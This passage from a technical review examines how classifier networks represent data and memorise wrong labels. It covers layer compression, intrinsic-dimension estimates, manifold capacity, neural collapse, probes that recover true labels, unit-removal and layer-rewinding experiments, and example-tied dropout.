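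The removal result also depends more on the compression result than it seems to, because removing the top patterns leaves only what the compressed approximation leaves out. Suppose ten patterns capture 95% of a layer's variance in a network trained on true labels, but only 50% in a memorising one. Removing those ten patterns leaves 5% of the variance in the first network and 50% in the second. Removing the same share of variance from both would be a fairer comparison.

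The effect of removing directions can depend on which ones are removed, as well as how many. *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (2026) identifies "noise" directions in models that represent images and text together. Removing these directions did not affect accuracy on ImageNet, while removing the same number of random directions usually lowered it.

### Keeping a few units per class

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, tested how few units in the penultimate layer are enough to classify accurately. They froze the hidden layers of trained networks and fitted a new readout with a penalty that combines the L1 and L2 norms. This penalty sets most weights to zero but lets strongly correlated units enter together. For ImageNet, about 20 of the 2,048 units per class were enough for nearly the original accuracy. That is still about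 20,000 weights across 1,000 classes, so the whole task may need many units even though each class needs few.

Wong and colleagues then kept only the units with the largest weights, or only the others. The table gives accuracy on test data for an ImageNet classifier, a classifier for ten kinds of place, and a language model that judges whether sentences from film reviews are positive:

| Task | Readout | All units | Largest weights only | All the others |
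|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (top 10) | Original | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| | Sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Places (top 10) | Original | 83.3% | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| | Sparse | 77.4% | 77.4% | 10.0% |
| Film reviews (top 5) | Original | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% |
| | Sparse | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |

With the original readout for places, the top units are enough on their own, but so are the remaining units together, which means the layer holds redundant information. With the sparse readout, the top units are sufficient and also necessary, since accuracy without them falls to the 10% expected from guessing. The hidden layers are the same in both cases, so whether a classifier relies on few units or many can depend on the readout alone.

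The film-review result shows that ranking units by weight can be misleading. The five units with the largest weights in the original readout are almost useless without the others, and removing them barely affects performance.

Later work supports the finding that sparse readouts can be accurate. *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability via Bayesian Non-negative Decision Layer* (2025) reports 75.7% accuracy on ImageNet using only 0.24% of the readout weights. *CI-CBM* (2026) studies networks that learn new classes in stages and classify images through named concepts. A sparse readout was slightly more accurate than a dense one, which relied weakly on many concepts.

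### Reducing the layer to random directions

Kalyoncuoglu and Miftachov (2025), in *High-Dimensional Search, Low-Dimensional Solution*, kept directions instead of units. They multiplied the penultimate activations of a trained network by a fixed matrix of random numbers, which left far fewer values, and trained a new readout on the result. For comparison, they also used PCA directions and directions learned together with the readout. The table shows the strongest compression they tried for each network:

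| Network and task | Values kept | Full layer | Random | PCA | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 100 kinds of image | 128 of 2,048 | 82.4% | 80.2% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| Vision transformer, 100 kinds of image | 64 of 768 | 94.0% | 93.3% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| BERT, three relations between sentences | 64 of 768 | 83.7% | 83.6% | 83.7% | 84.0% |

The paper's abstract reports a loss of around 1% for up to 16-fold compression, but ResNet-50, the only network compressed that far, lost 2.2 percentage points. All the runs used one random seed, so the small differences between methods could be due to chance.

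Random directions work because a random projection roughly preserves the distances between points, so classes that form well-separated clusters stay separated. The compression ratio makes the ResNet-50 result look more surprising than it is, because 99 well-chosen directions are enough for any 100-class readout, even in a memorising network. Because the readout is new, the experiment is a probe and doesn't test what the original network relied on.

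### Why a memorising network is needed for comparison

The fact that a few directions are enough to preserve a classifier's accuracy is weak evidence that it generalises. If a researcher measures accuracy on new data, as in both of these compression studies, that accuracy already shows generalisation without the count of directions. If the researcher measures training accuracy, a memorising network may also need only a few directions. Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, found that the penultimate layer separates training images into their assigned classes even when some labels are corrupted. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) concludes that this clustering is mainly a result of optimisation. A random projection would probably preserve the clusters too.

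A hidden layer can contain directions that reveal the true labels even when the network itself classifies new images poorly. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2025) used PCA to fit a subspace to each class's activations in a hidden layer, then assigned new images to the class whose subspace was closest in angle. In an MNIST network trained with 80% of its labels randomised, this method had over 80% test accuracy, compared with 34% for the network itself. Even when all the training labels were random, subspaces fitted using the true labels classified 95% of new digits correctly.

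Part of this is probably information the layers passed on from the pixels, since MNIST digits are easy to tell apart. In a network trained on CIFAR-100 with fully random labels, the same procedure reached only 4% accuracy, while guessing would give 1%. Still, the MNIST network had directions sufficient for the true task but did not use them to generalise.

No fixed number of directions marks a good representation. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) compares models that turn text into vectors. gte-Qwen2 lost very little classification accuracy when only 8 of its dimensions were kept, while E5-large lost about 13 points with 128. A small set can also succeed by luck. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) kept only randomly chosen directions in a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. As few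 as three could match the full model, but other random choices did far worse.

The count is easier to interpret when compared with the count for a memorising network. Collins and colleagues could interpret their curves because their networks had the same architecture and perfect training accuracy but different levels of corruption. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) makes a similar comparison across several architectures and finds that the inner layers have a much higher rank with random labels than with true ones.

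Galanti and colleagues use the comparison to bound test error, but they measure depth instead of the number of directions. They define a network's effective depth as the first layer at which assigning each training image to the nearest class average makes almost no mistakes. In an MNIST network with ten hidden layers, the effective depth was layer 5 with true labels and layer 10 when 2% of the labels were corrupted.

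The bound treats a network's mistakes on new images as wrong labels that the network fits. Suppose a network trained on one set of images misclassifies 10% of a second set. It then fits the first set with correct labels and the second with 10% of the labels wrong. If fitting that many random errors requires more depth than the network effectively uses, the network's true error rate is probably below 10%. This assumes that its mistakes are spread like random errors and that fitting more random errors never takes less depth.

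For MNIST, the bound was 10% and the true error was 0.75%. For Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the bound was 20% and the true error was 10%. For CIFAR-10, the bound was 66% and the true error was 27%, which makes the bound too loose to be much use in practice. The conventional bounds that Galanti and colleagues computed for the same networks were much looser: all exceeded 1,000, although an error rate cannot exceed 1 (100%).

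## The dimension of each class's representations, layer by layer

PCA and random projections count linear directions, but a group of activations may lie on a curved surface that spans many directions even though a few variables can describe it. Several studies have therefore measured the shape and size of groups of activations. They found that the late layers of a memorising network cluster training examples by their false labels, so a compact last layer doesn't show that the network has learned a simple rule. Many of these networks, not only those trained on MNIST, also keep directions that can be used to recover the true labels.

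### Estimating the number of variables

The intrinsic dimension of a set of activations is the number of variables needed to describe where they lie. If we photograph a toy as it rotates on a turntable, only the angle changes, so the activations for those photographs form a closed curve with an intrinsic dimension of 1. The curve may still bend through hundreds of directions, and most of them would be included in the dimension measured by PCA.

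A common estimator, TwoNN, uses only each point's two nearest neighbours. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, introduced it partly because such small neighbourhoods reduce the effect of curvature and uneven density. Let r₁ and r₂ be the distances from a point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and let μ = r₂/r₁. The volume of a ball in d dimensions grows as the d-th power of its radius. If the points are spread evenly at this scale, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂, so

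Pr[μ > t] = t⁻ᵈ for t ≥ 1.

The maximum-likelihood estimate from N points is

d = N / Σ ln μᵢ.

A point's second-nearest neighbour is typically twice as far away as its nearest in one dimension, but only 3.5% further in 20 dimensions and 0.7% further in 100. High dimensions are therefore hard to tell apart. The estimates are accurate up to about 20 dimensions and tend to be too low above that.

### Dimension and test accuracy

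Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, applied TwoNN to 14 image networks trained on ImageNet. The estimated intrinsic dimension of a single class's representations typically rose in the early layers, to between 100 and 120 in the larger networks, then fell towards the output.

The dimension of the last hidden layer was estimated using about 2,000 training images from all the classes. The estimates ranged from about 12 for the 152-layer ResNet to 25 for AlexNet, although these layers have between 512 and 4,096 units. Networks with lower estimates made fewer errors on test images (r = 0.94 between dimension and error). For VGG-16, the estimate was about 18, while capturing 90% of the variance with PCA took about 200 directions.

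The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. It reached 0.99 among the five ResNets, but those networks differ mainly in depth, which could affect both dimension and accuracy. Jiang and colleagues illustrated this problem with an imaginary measure that only detects depth. The sample of 2,000 images from 1,000 classes also has only about two images per class, so many nearest neighbours must come from different classes. The estimate therefore probably reflects how the classes are arranged more than the shape of any one class.

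Ansuini and colleagues also trained a small network on MNIST with shuffled labels. It fitted every training label, but the estimated dimension of its representations rose in the second half of the network, whereas it fell with true labels. This fits the idea that memorising takes more variables, although the evidence comes from one small network.

Low dimension is not always better. For networks that predict numbers instead of classes, *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) reports that test error was low when the outputs had about the same dimension as the targets, and higher when the outputs had a lower dimension than the targets.

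### What a rising estimate means

*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) proves that a layer cannot increase the true intrinsic dimension of a network's activations if it stretches distances by at most a constant factor, as most standard layers do. The rising curves therefore cannot show the true dimension. The paper reports the same rise within single ImageNet classes and in three language models.

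The estimates can rise because TwoNN measures dimension at the distance between neighbouring samples, while the true dimension is defined at vanishingly small distances. For example, if 100 points are scattered along a strip 1,000 units long and one unit wide, neighbours are about ten units apart. At that distance the strip looks like a line, so the estimate is about 1, even though the true dimension is 2. If a layer stretches the width a thousandfold, the same points spread over a square and the estimate rises to about 2.

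Ansuini and colleagues showed the effect in reverse by shifting the brightness of each MNIST image by a large random amount, which lowered the estimated dimension of the images from about 13 to 3. The estimate fell because the added variation in brightness was so large that it hid the other differences between images. A network trained on these images showed the usual rise in dimension in its early layers, presumably because it shrank the brightness differences relative to the other differences.

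Schulte and Rügamer conclude that these estimates do not indicate the true dimension, even when used only to compare layers. The estimates may still be useful for measuring how many kinds of variation are visible at a given scale. Under this interpretation, the late rise with shuffled labels means that the network magnified small differences between images, which it must do in some form to give two similar digits different labels.

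### Dimension during training

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Dimensionality-Driven Learning with Noisy Labels*, followed the estimated dimension while networks fitted wrong labels. Their estimator is similar to TwoNN but uses k neighbours:

d(x) = −[(1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ/r_max)]⁻¹,

where rᵢ is the distance from x to its i-th neighbour and r_max is the largest of these distances. They averaged it over 1,280 test images in the second-to-last layer, without separating the classes.

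With true labels, the dimension fell during training and then levelled off. With 40% of the labels wrong, it first fell while test accuracy rose, then climbed as the network fitted the wrong labels and test accuracy declined. Ma and colleagues suggest that a mislabelled image gradually moves into the region of its false class, where it is an outlier, and that the surrounding region needs more dimensions to accommodate it.

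They used this turning point to limit memorising. When the dimension starts to climb, their method returns to the previous epoch and from then on blends each training label with the network's own prediction. The prediction gets more weight as training continues and as the dimension rises. On MNIST with 60% of labels wrong, the method reached 94.7% test accuracy, compared with 45.5% for ordinary training. Two older methods that also blend labels with predictions, but don't monitor dimension, reached at most 50.5%, so the timing and weighting seem to matter. The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels wrong, where the method reached 83.4% and the best competitor 82.8%.

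A rising dimension does not always mean that a network is overfitting. In a CIFAR-10 network that did not overfit substantially, Ansuini and colleagues saw the dimension of the last hidden layer drop and then slowly rise.

### How late layers regroup mislabelled images

*On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues, 2021) measures how easily a linear readout can separate whole classes. In a layer with N dimensions, the activations of each of P classes form a cloud of points. If each cloud is assigned to one of two sides at random, the manifold capacity is the ratio P/N at which a flat boundary can separate the sides about half the time. A high capacity means that a few dimensions are enough to separate many classes.

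Stephenson and colleagues used 100 classes with 50 examples each. If the examples in a class have nothing in common, the task amounts to separating 5,000 unrelated points. This is known to take about one dimension for every two points, or 2,500 dimensions, which gives a capacity of 0.04 classes per dimension. If each class shrinks to a single point, 50 dimensions are enough and the capacity is 2.

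Three other quantities help to explain the capacity. They depend on the points in each cloud that determine where the boundary goes. The radius measures how far these points spread from the cloud's centre, and the dimension measures how many directions they spread in. This dimension is not the intrinsic dimension that TwoNN estimates. The third quantity is the correlation between the centres of different clouds. Capacity is higher when all three are lower.

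The main results come from VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-100 with some of the labels permuted at random. Stephenson and colleagues compared four sets of images:

| Set | Label in training | Label in the analysis | Late-layer capacity as the network memorises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpermuted | True | True | Changes little |
| Permuted | Random | The same random label | Rises sharply |
| Restored | Random | True | Falls |
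| Test | None | True | Falls |

The permuted and restored sets contain the same images. Only the label used to group them differs.

When test accuracy was highest, the network grouped the restored images by their true classes about as well as it grouped the test images, although it was training on false labels for the restored images. The capacity of the permuted set was still close to 0.04. By the end of training, the late layers had regrouped these images by their false labels. The radius and dimension of the permuted clouds had fallen, and the true classes were tangled together again. The early layers had hardly changed.

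The network learns the true classes first because correctly labelled images pull its weights in the same direction. For the weight from unit j to class c, the part of the gradient that depends on the labels is

−mean over all examples of [label is c] × (hⱼ(x) − h̄ⱼ),

where the bracket is 1 if the example has label c and 0 otherwise, and h̄ⱼ is the unit's mean activation. Suppose a unit's activation is on average 0.2 higher for ships than for other images, with a standard deviation of 1. Over 250 correctly labelled ships, the deviations average about 0.2. Over 250 random images labelled "ship", they average out to zero, give or take 0.06. Features that many examples share therefore dominate early training.

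Stephenson and colleagues tested whether the late layers were responsible for the memorising by taking a network trained for 1,000 epochs and resetting one layer's parameters to their values at an earlier epoch. Resetting only the last convolutional layer restored test accuracy to more than 90% of its best value, even though the three layers after it kept their final parameters. Resetting an early layer did not have this effect.

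So changing one late layer can undo most of the damage, but that layer may not hold all the memorised information, since memorising may depend on several layers together. Maini and colleagues dispute that memorised examples are confined to the last layers.

### Why dimension falls in one study and rises in another

Ma and colleagues found that dimension rises as a network memorises, while Stephenson and colleagues found that it falls for the memorised examples. Both results can be right because the two groups measured different quantities on different images.

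Suppose the training set contains one frog labelled "ship" and another labelled "horse". As the network memorises them, the first frog's representation moves towards the ships and the second's towards the horses, so the groups defined by the training labels become more compact. A new frog that resembles one of these two moves part of the way towards the same class, so the representations of new frogs spread out in more directions than before. The dimension can therefore fall for memorised training images while it rises for test images.

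The restored and test sets support this explanation, because their true classes became harder to separate while the permuted set became easier to separate. Stephenson and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths with 10% label noise. As width increased, test accuracy rose, fell and rose again. Their measure of the test images' dimension followed the opposite pattern.

The choice of measure also matters because "compact" can mean that a class varies in few ways or that it varies very little. TwoNN and the estimator used by Ma and colleagues depend only on ratios of distances, so their estimates stay the same if a class shrinks a hundredfold without changing shape, as long as its points' neighbours still belong to the class. Capacity would rise, because the class has become smaller relative to the gaps between classes.

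### Neural collapse

Towards the end of training, each class often shrinks almost to a single point in the penultimate layer, and the points for different classes end up equally far apart. Researchers call this neural collapse. Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, measure the shrinking with

NC = 1/(c(c − 1)) × Σᵢ﹤ⱼ (Varᵢ + Varⱼ)/‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖²,

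where c is the number of classes, μᵢ is the centre of class i, and Varᵢ is the mean squared distance of its members from that centre. Two classes with a variance of 1 and centres 10 units apart score 0.01. Lower scores mean tighter classes.

A network trained on random labels can also collapse, even though collapse looks like the ideal compact encoding, with thousands of images sharing one activation vector. If a network is flexible enough to place each training image anywhere in its last hidden layer, the best arrangement depends only on the labels. The loss is then low when images with the same label sit together, whatever they show. Galanti and colleagues found this clustering with corrupted labels, and the permuted images of Stephenson and colleagues also moved towards it.

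Collapse on the training images leads to generalisation only if new images also fall into the right clusters, which it doesn't guarantee. Adilova and colleagues nevertheless describe collapse as sufficient for generalisation, because it makes the classes linearly separable. Collapse isn't necessary either. They point to reversible networks, which generalise very well despite having little ability to collapse their inputs.

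### Tight classes can still hold details

A network can squeeze all images of ships into a tiny region and still keep the information that distinguishes one from another. Suppose 5,000 training images of ships have activations that differ only in the sixth decimal place. The class is extremely tight, but anyone who can read that decimal place can still identify each image, which takes about 12 bits.

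Adilova and colleagues tested how closely geometric compression is related to information compression. Geometric compression is how tightly each class clusters, measured by NC. Information compression is low mutual information between the input and the activations, so the activations reveal little about the particular input. In an ordinary network with continuous inputs, the mutual information is infinite in theory because activations have unlimited precision. The researchers therefore studied networks that add random noise to a hidden layer or multiply its activations by random factors (Gaussian dropout).

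Across about 500 models, eight architectures and five datasets, models with more tightly clustered classes mostly kept more information about the input, the opposite of what earlier work had suggested. The rank correlation between NC, which is lower for tighter classes, and mutual information on training data was −0.75 for additive noise and −0.46 for dropout. In the additive noise experiments, one training setting controlled the balance between accuracy and information. Raising it both tightened the classes and increased the information, so the correlation there may come from that setting rather than a direct link between the two.

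In some dropout experiments the correlation was positive. Adilova and colleagues suspect that generalisation affects both quantities, but leave this for later work. Their networks learned from true labels, so the results do not compare memorising with learning a rule, but they undermine the idea that a network with tight classes must have forgotten its individual training examples.

### Recovering true labels from networks that memorised false ones

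Stephenson and colleagues found that early layers still grouped images by their true classes after the network had memorised false labels. Ketha and Ramaswamy asked whether a probe could use such information to classify new images. They call this ability latent generalisation and measure it by the test accuracy of a probe on a hidden layer, rather than the network's own test accuracy.

Their first probe is the subspace method that recovered true labels from MNIST networks. For each class, it adds a negative copy of every activation vector, so that the subspace passes through the origin, and keeps enough PCA directions to explain 99% of the variance. Picking the subspace closest in angle to a new image is the same as choosing the class c with the largest value of

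(h · p₁ᶜ)² + (h · p₂ᶜ)² + …,

where h is the image's activation vector and the p's are the PCA directions for class c.

The table shows how much the probe's test accuracy exceeded the network's own when the probe used the same corrupted labels as the network. The figures are relative, so 100% means twice the network's accuracy.

| Network and data | 20% corrupted | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
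| Fully connected, MNIST | 11% | 32% | 75% | 160% |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 7% | 34% | 85% | 189% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 34% | 53% | 65% | 45% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | −0.4% | 20% | 67% | 119% |

At 80% corruption, the Fashion-MNIST network classified about 25% of new images correctly, and the probe classified about 75% correctly. All the figures are for the layer with the highest test accuracy, so they are slightly optimistic.

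The probe can learn from such poor labels because replaced labels are spread over all the classes. With ten classes and 80% corruption, about 28% of the images labelled "ship" are ships, and about 8% come from each of the other classes. Ships are the largest group, so a simple summary of these images is weighted towards real ships. A more flexible classifier also fits the individual errors. At 100% corruption, ships are no longer the largest group, and the probe needs the true labels. With them, it reached 69% on Fashion-MNIST, between its results for MNIST and CIFAR-100.

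Ketha and Ramaswamy also ran the opposite test, fitting the probe with corrupted labels on networks trained with true ones. In some cases, the probe could reproduce many of the false labels. A network that has learned the rule can therefore keep enough detail for another classifier to memorise false labels.

### One direction per class

The subspace probe may use many directions and squares their values, so its success could come more from the probe than from the network. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, therefore built a linear probe with a single direction per class. This direction, v_c, is the first PCA direction of the class's activations, with its sign chosen so that their average projection onto it is positive. The probe assigns each image to the class with the largest v_c · h, where h is the image's activation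 vector.

This simpler probe often did better than the subspace probe, especially when many labels were corrupted. It also usually beat logistic regression, a standard linear probe. Ketha and Ramaswamy suggest that logistic regression does worse because it is trained to fit the corrupted labels. The subspace probe remained better in the early layers of ResNet-18, each of which outputs 16,384 values.

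Some of this accuracy comes from the pixels rather than training, since both probes can also classify images from the activations of an untrained network with random parameters. At low corruption, both probes did better on trained networks, but at 80% corruption the subspace probe did better on the untrained network in three cases. One was the fully connected MNIST network with the 160% gain in the table, so that gain is little evidence of what the network learned. The linear probe did better on the untrained network in only one case, AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet at 80% corruption, so it gives better evidence that training created useful directions.

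In most of the networks, the subspace probe's accuracy rose with the network's test accuracy early in training. Once the network began to memorise, its test accuracy fell sharply, while the probe's accuracy fell less in the best layers and then levelled off. Memorising therefore damaged the network's answers more than it damaged the information in those layers.

The linear probe can also be used to repair the network. Ketha and Ramaswamy replaced the readout weights for each class c with v_c and set the constants to zero, so the network gave exactly the same answers as the probe on its last hidden layer. In most cases this improved test accuracy without further training. The main exception was ResNet-18, where the edit often lowered accuracy at the lower corruption levels. No probe on that network's later layers did better than the network itself, so there was no gain to transfer.

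After the edit, accuracy on the corrupted training labels generally fell to about the share of those labels that were still correct, which is 64% for ten classes at 40% corruption. The edited networks had mostly stopped reproducing the false labels and kept the rule, even though their hidden layers were unchanged. Deleting the noise coordinates had the same effect on the linear classifier, which then got only its flipped examples wrong.

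Ketha and Ramaswamy also made the edit after 40 epochs and then trained for another 60 on the corrupted labels. Test accuracy jumped, then in many cases fell again, though usually not as far as it did without the edit. Each of these results comes from a single run.

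## How many units a single memorised example depends on

Manifold capacity and intrinsic dimension describe groups of images, so they don't show how much of a network one training example depends on. Maini and colleagues measured this by removing units until the network's prediction for a single image changed. This took about five removals on average for mislabelled images and about sixteen for correctly labelled ones. They conclude that a few units are responsible for each memorised example. But the count could be low because memorised predictions are easier to change, even if many units contribute to them.

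### Removing units until one answer changes

Maini and colleagues trained a small residual network, ResNet-9, on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels changed to a wrong class. For a training image x with label y, their search looks for units that matter a lot to this image and little to others. It uses the gradient of

ℓ(x, y) − L,

where ℓ(x, y) is the network's loss on the image and L is its average loss on a random batch of training images. The search picks the unit with the largest gradient, sets it to zero, recomputes the gradient and picks again. It stops when the network's answer for x changes.

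Subtracting L helps prevent the search from changing the answer by wrecking the whole network. To guard against adversarial weaknesses, where a tiny, well-chosen change makes a network fail, the researchers add random noise to x and average the network's output over five noisy copies. They also average each image's count over 30 training runs.

The search covered 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled training images. Mislabelled images needed 5.1 units removed on average, compared with 15.7 for correctly labelled ones, and more than 90% of the mislabelled images needed fewer than ten. Removing the units found for a mislabelled image left accuracy on the rest of the training set about 10 percentage points higher than removing those found for a correctly labelled image. For both groups, the units came from several layers, in similar proportions.

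The count can also be used to find labelling errors, since a low count suggests a wrong label. Its AUC was 0.89, meaning a random mislabelled image had a lower count than a random correctly labelled one about 89% of the time. An existing method based on how late in training the network learns an example scored 0.87, and another based on how soon the network forgets the example once training continues without it scored 0.93. The advantage of the unit count is that it needs only the trained network, with no record of its training.

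### What a low count can mean

The search finds the smallest set of units whose joint removal changes the answer. This can differ from the number of units that contribute to the answer. Suppose, as in the calculations for random removal, that an answer needs several parts and is lost once every copy of any one part is gone:

| What the answer needs | Units involved | Removals needed to flip it | Survives random removal of 50% |
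|---|---|---|---|
| One part, 5 copies | 5 | 5 | 0.97 |
| One part, 16 copies | 16 | 16 | 0.99998 |
| 20 parts, 5 copies each | 100 | 5 | 0.53 |

The answer in the last row involves the most units but flips as easily as the one in the first row. A count of five therefore shows that an answer has few spare units, but the answer could involve five units or a hundred.

Another possibility is that mislabelled images start closer to the decision boundary. If the class scores differ by 5 for a mislabelled image and by 15 for a correctly labelled one, and removing each unit narrows the gap by 1, the answers will change after about 5 and 15 removals, even if both draw on the same number of units. A mislabelled frog also has a strong alternative answer, "frog", which the network has learned from thousands of other images.

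Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (2023), in *The Missing Margin*, found that mislabelled images had much smaller margins than correctly labelled images in the same network, meaning they sat closer to the boundary. An image's margin is the smallest change to its pixels, in Euclidean distance, that changes the network's answer. They measured this for 10,000 training images, using networks trained on MNIST with 20% of labels wrong and on CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong, and found the same pattern on both datasets.

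One reason is that a mislabelled frog looks like other frogs, which have a different label, so the boundary has to pass between them. This explains only part of the effect. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) finds that actual margins are much smaller than the distance to the nearest differently labelled image would allow. Theunissen and colleagues also found small margins for training images that they had replaced with random pixels, although on MNIST these were far from every other image.

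The safeguards in the unit search may widen the gap between the counts. Some noisy copies of an image with a small margin may already fall on the wrong side of the boundary, so fewer removals are needed to change the average. For correctly labelled images, subtracting L makes the search avoid the units they depend on most, because other images of the same class depend on those units too. The count of 15.7 is therefore high partly because the search has to change the prediction for one frog image while preserving the predictions for other frogs. The counts support the weaker conclusion that memorised answers rely on units that other images share less.

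Removing 5 units would normally damage other images less than removing 16, so the smaller damage doesn't settle the question either. A better test would compare images with equal margins, or measure what share of an image's lead in class score each unit provides. Maini and colleagues do not control for margin, and Theunissen and colleagues do not remove units, so neither study shows how much of the gap comes from margins.

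### Are memorised labels stored in the last layers?

Many researchers had located memorisation in the last few layers. Much of the evidence came from probes that classify an image by its nearest neighbours in a given layer. Baldock and colleagues found that such probes predict a mislabelled image's training label only in the final layers. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, calls the last-layer view a reasonable inference from such results, then contrasts it with the findings of Maini and colleagues.

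A probe shows where the false label becomes readable, which may not be where the network stores the information that produces it. Maini and colleagues therefore changed the layers themselves. In the rewinding experiment, they reset one layer of a fully trained network to its parameters from an earlier epoch. Until about epoch 30 of 50, the networks had predicted the false label for fewer than 20% of the mislabelled images. Rewinding one of the last layers to before that point had little effect, although it should have erased many of the false labels if those layers stored them. The layers that did matter varied with the architecture and dataset, and mostly mattered for correctly labelled images too.

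Stephenson and colleagues, by contrast, undid most of the damage from memorising by rewinding one late layer to its weights from earlier in training. The two results do not directly contradict each other. Stephenson and colleagues trained a different network for 1,000 epochs and measured accuracy on new images, whereas Maini and colleagues measured how many false training labels the network still predicted. Rewinding can also mislead because some layers stop changing earlier than others, and rewinding those layers has little effect whatever they store.

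The retraining experiment avoids this problem. Maini and colleagues reset one layer to its random starting values, froze the others, and trained the reset layer only on correctly labelled images. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their false labels, although the reset layer had not been retrained on them. The other layers must therefore have contained enough information to produce those labels. For example, if earlier layers already represent a frog labelled "ship" much like the real ships, a retrained last layer will classify it as a ship.

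The original layer may still have stored something, because two layers could hold the same information, and each would then seem redundant when tested alone. Failing to recover the false labels is even less informative, because retraining can reach a solution that fits the correct labels but is incompatible with the memorised ones. When the researchers retrained the fifth layer of an MNIST network, accuracy on the mislabelled images rose above 70% but ended below 10%.

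Maini and colleagues also found that the mislabelled tenth of the data contributed about as much to the gradient in each layer as the other nine tenths, in nearly the opposite direction. They take this as a sign that overfitting to wrong labels may not be benign. But they also report that the total gradient was much smaller than either contribution, and two vectors that nearly cancel must have similar lengths and nearly opposite directions. The finding may therefore show mainly that training had nearly balanced the two groups.

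Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, ran similar tests on language models. They fine-tuned four 12-layer models on 12 text classification tasks with 15% of the labels changed. To test a layer, they either retrained it or replaced it with the same layer from a model trained on the original labels. They first checked the methods on models in which only two known layers could learn the mislabelled task. Retraining and replacing layers identified those two almost perfectly, while methods based on gradients and probes ranked one of them first only just over 60% of the time.

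In most cases, changing any single layer undid less than 15% of the memorisation. In the two tasks examined most closely, undoing all of it required changing 7 to 10 adjacent layers. Mislabelled examples moved gradually from the centre of their true class towards the centre of their false one, starting in the first layers. Replacing the bottom six layers stopped this in every task, but replacing the top six did so in only a few.

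Early layers mattered more overall, but later layers mattered more in tasks where the models generalised better. This could help explain why studies of accurate image classifiers so often point to the last layers. Dankers and Titov analysed the mislabelled examples as a group, so a single example might depend on fewer layers than the group does.

Maini and colleagues also found the same retraining results for atypical images with correct labels, and no layer seemed essential for these images. But they did not repeat the unit search on them, so the count of five units applies only to mislabelled images.

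### Example-tied dropout

Maini and colleagues also designed a training method, example-tied dropout, that directs memorisation to chosen units. It works as follows:

1. In each layer, a fixed share of units, the generalisation units, stays on for every image.
2. Each training image gets its own fixed subset of the remaining units, the memorisation units.
3. When the network trains on an image, only the generalisation units and that image's memorisation units are on.
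4. After training, the researchers switch off all the memorisation units.

The generalisation units are on for every image, so they can learn features that many images share. A false label that contradicts those features is easier to fit with units that are on for fewer images.

The table shows accuracy before and after switching off the memorisation units. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers. For mislabelled images, "accuracy" is how often the network gives the false training label. The last column is a rough estimate of how often a network that had never seen the false labels would match them by chance. It is calculated by dividing that network's test error equally among the nine wrong classes.

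| Dataset | Mislabelled | Clean | Test | Accidental matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% | 1.9% |
| MNIST | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% | 0.1% |
| SVHN | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% | 1.2% |

Nearly all the false labels disappeared, and test accuracy rose slightly. CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary dropout or sparsity at a comparable setting still fitted more than 99% of the false labels.

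Accuracy on correctly labelled training images fell by up to 9 percentage points. Most of the images behind this drop were ambiguous, exceptional or mislabelled in the original dataset. Using more generalisation units made the drop smaller but increased memorisation. When each image had 20% of the units for memorising, raising the generalisation share from 10% to 60% increased accuracy on clean images from 86.9% to 95.0%, and on mislabelled ones from 2.8% to 6.9%.

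Each image depends on many memorisation units, which it shares with other images. Maini and colleagues give the CIFAR-10 settings as 40% generalisation units and 20% memorisation units per image. If both percentages are of the whole layer, the memorisation units make up 60% of it, and each is active for about a third of the training images. Only the combination of units is specific to an image. The experiment shows only that training can separate memorisation from the general rule, since nothing in ordinary training requires a network to keep them in different units.

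### Units that respond to a single image

Another approach is to look for units that respond to something found in only one training image. Hartley and Tsaftaris (2022) were concerned about cases such as a patient's name left on one X-ray. In *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks*, they added a small letter A to the corner of one image in a standard dataset and trained networks on that dataset.

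The networks sometimes learned to associate the letter with that image's class. In the five clearest MNIST cases, the average probability they gave this class was 41–52% for images with the letter and 37–46% for images with a random patch instead. Dropout, data augmentation and early stopping did not prevent the effect. However, the same image could show it in one training run but not in another with a different random seed.

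Hartley and Tsaftaris trained 100 MNIST networks, each with the letter in the corner of a different image, and recorded which units in a late hidden layer switched on only when the letter was present. On average, unit 41 responded to the letter but not to random patches. Unit 175 responded to both, so it probably detects any change in that corner.

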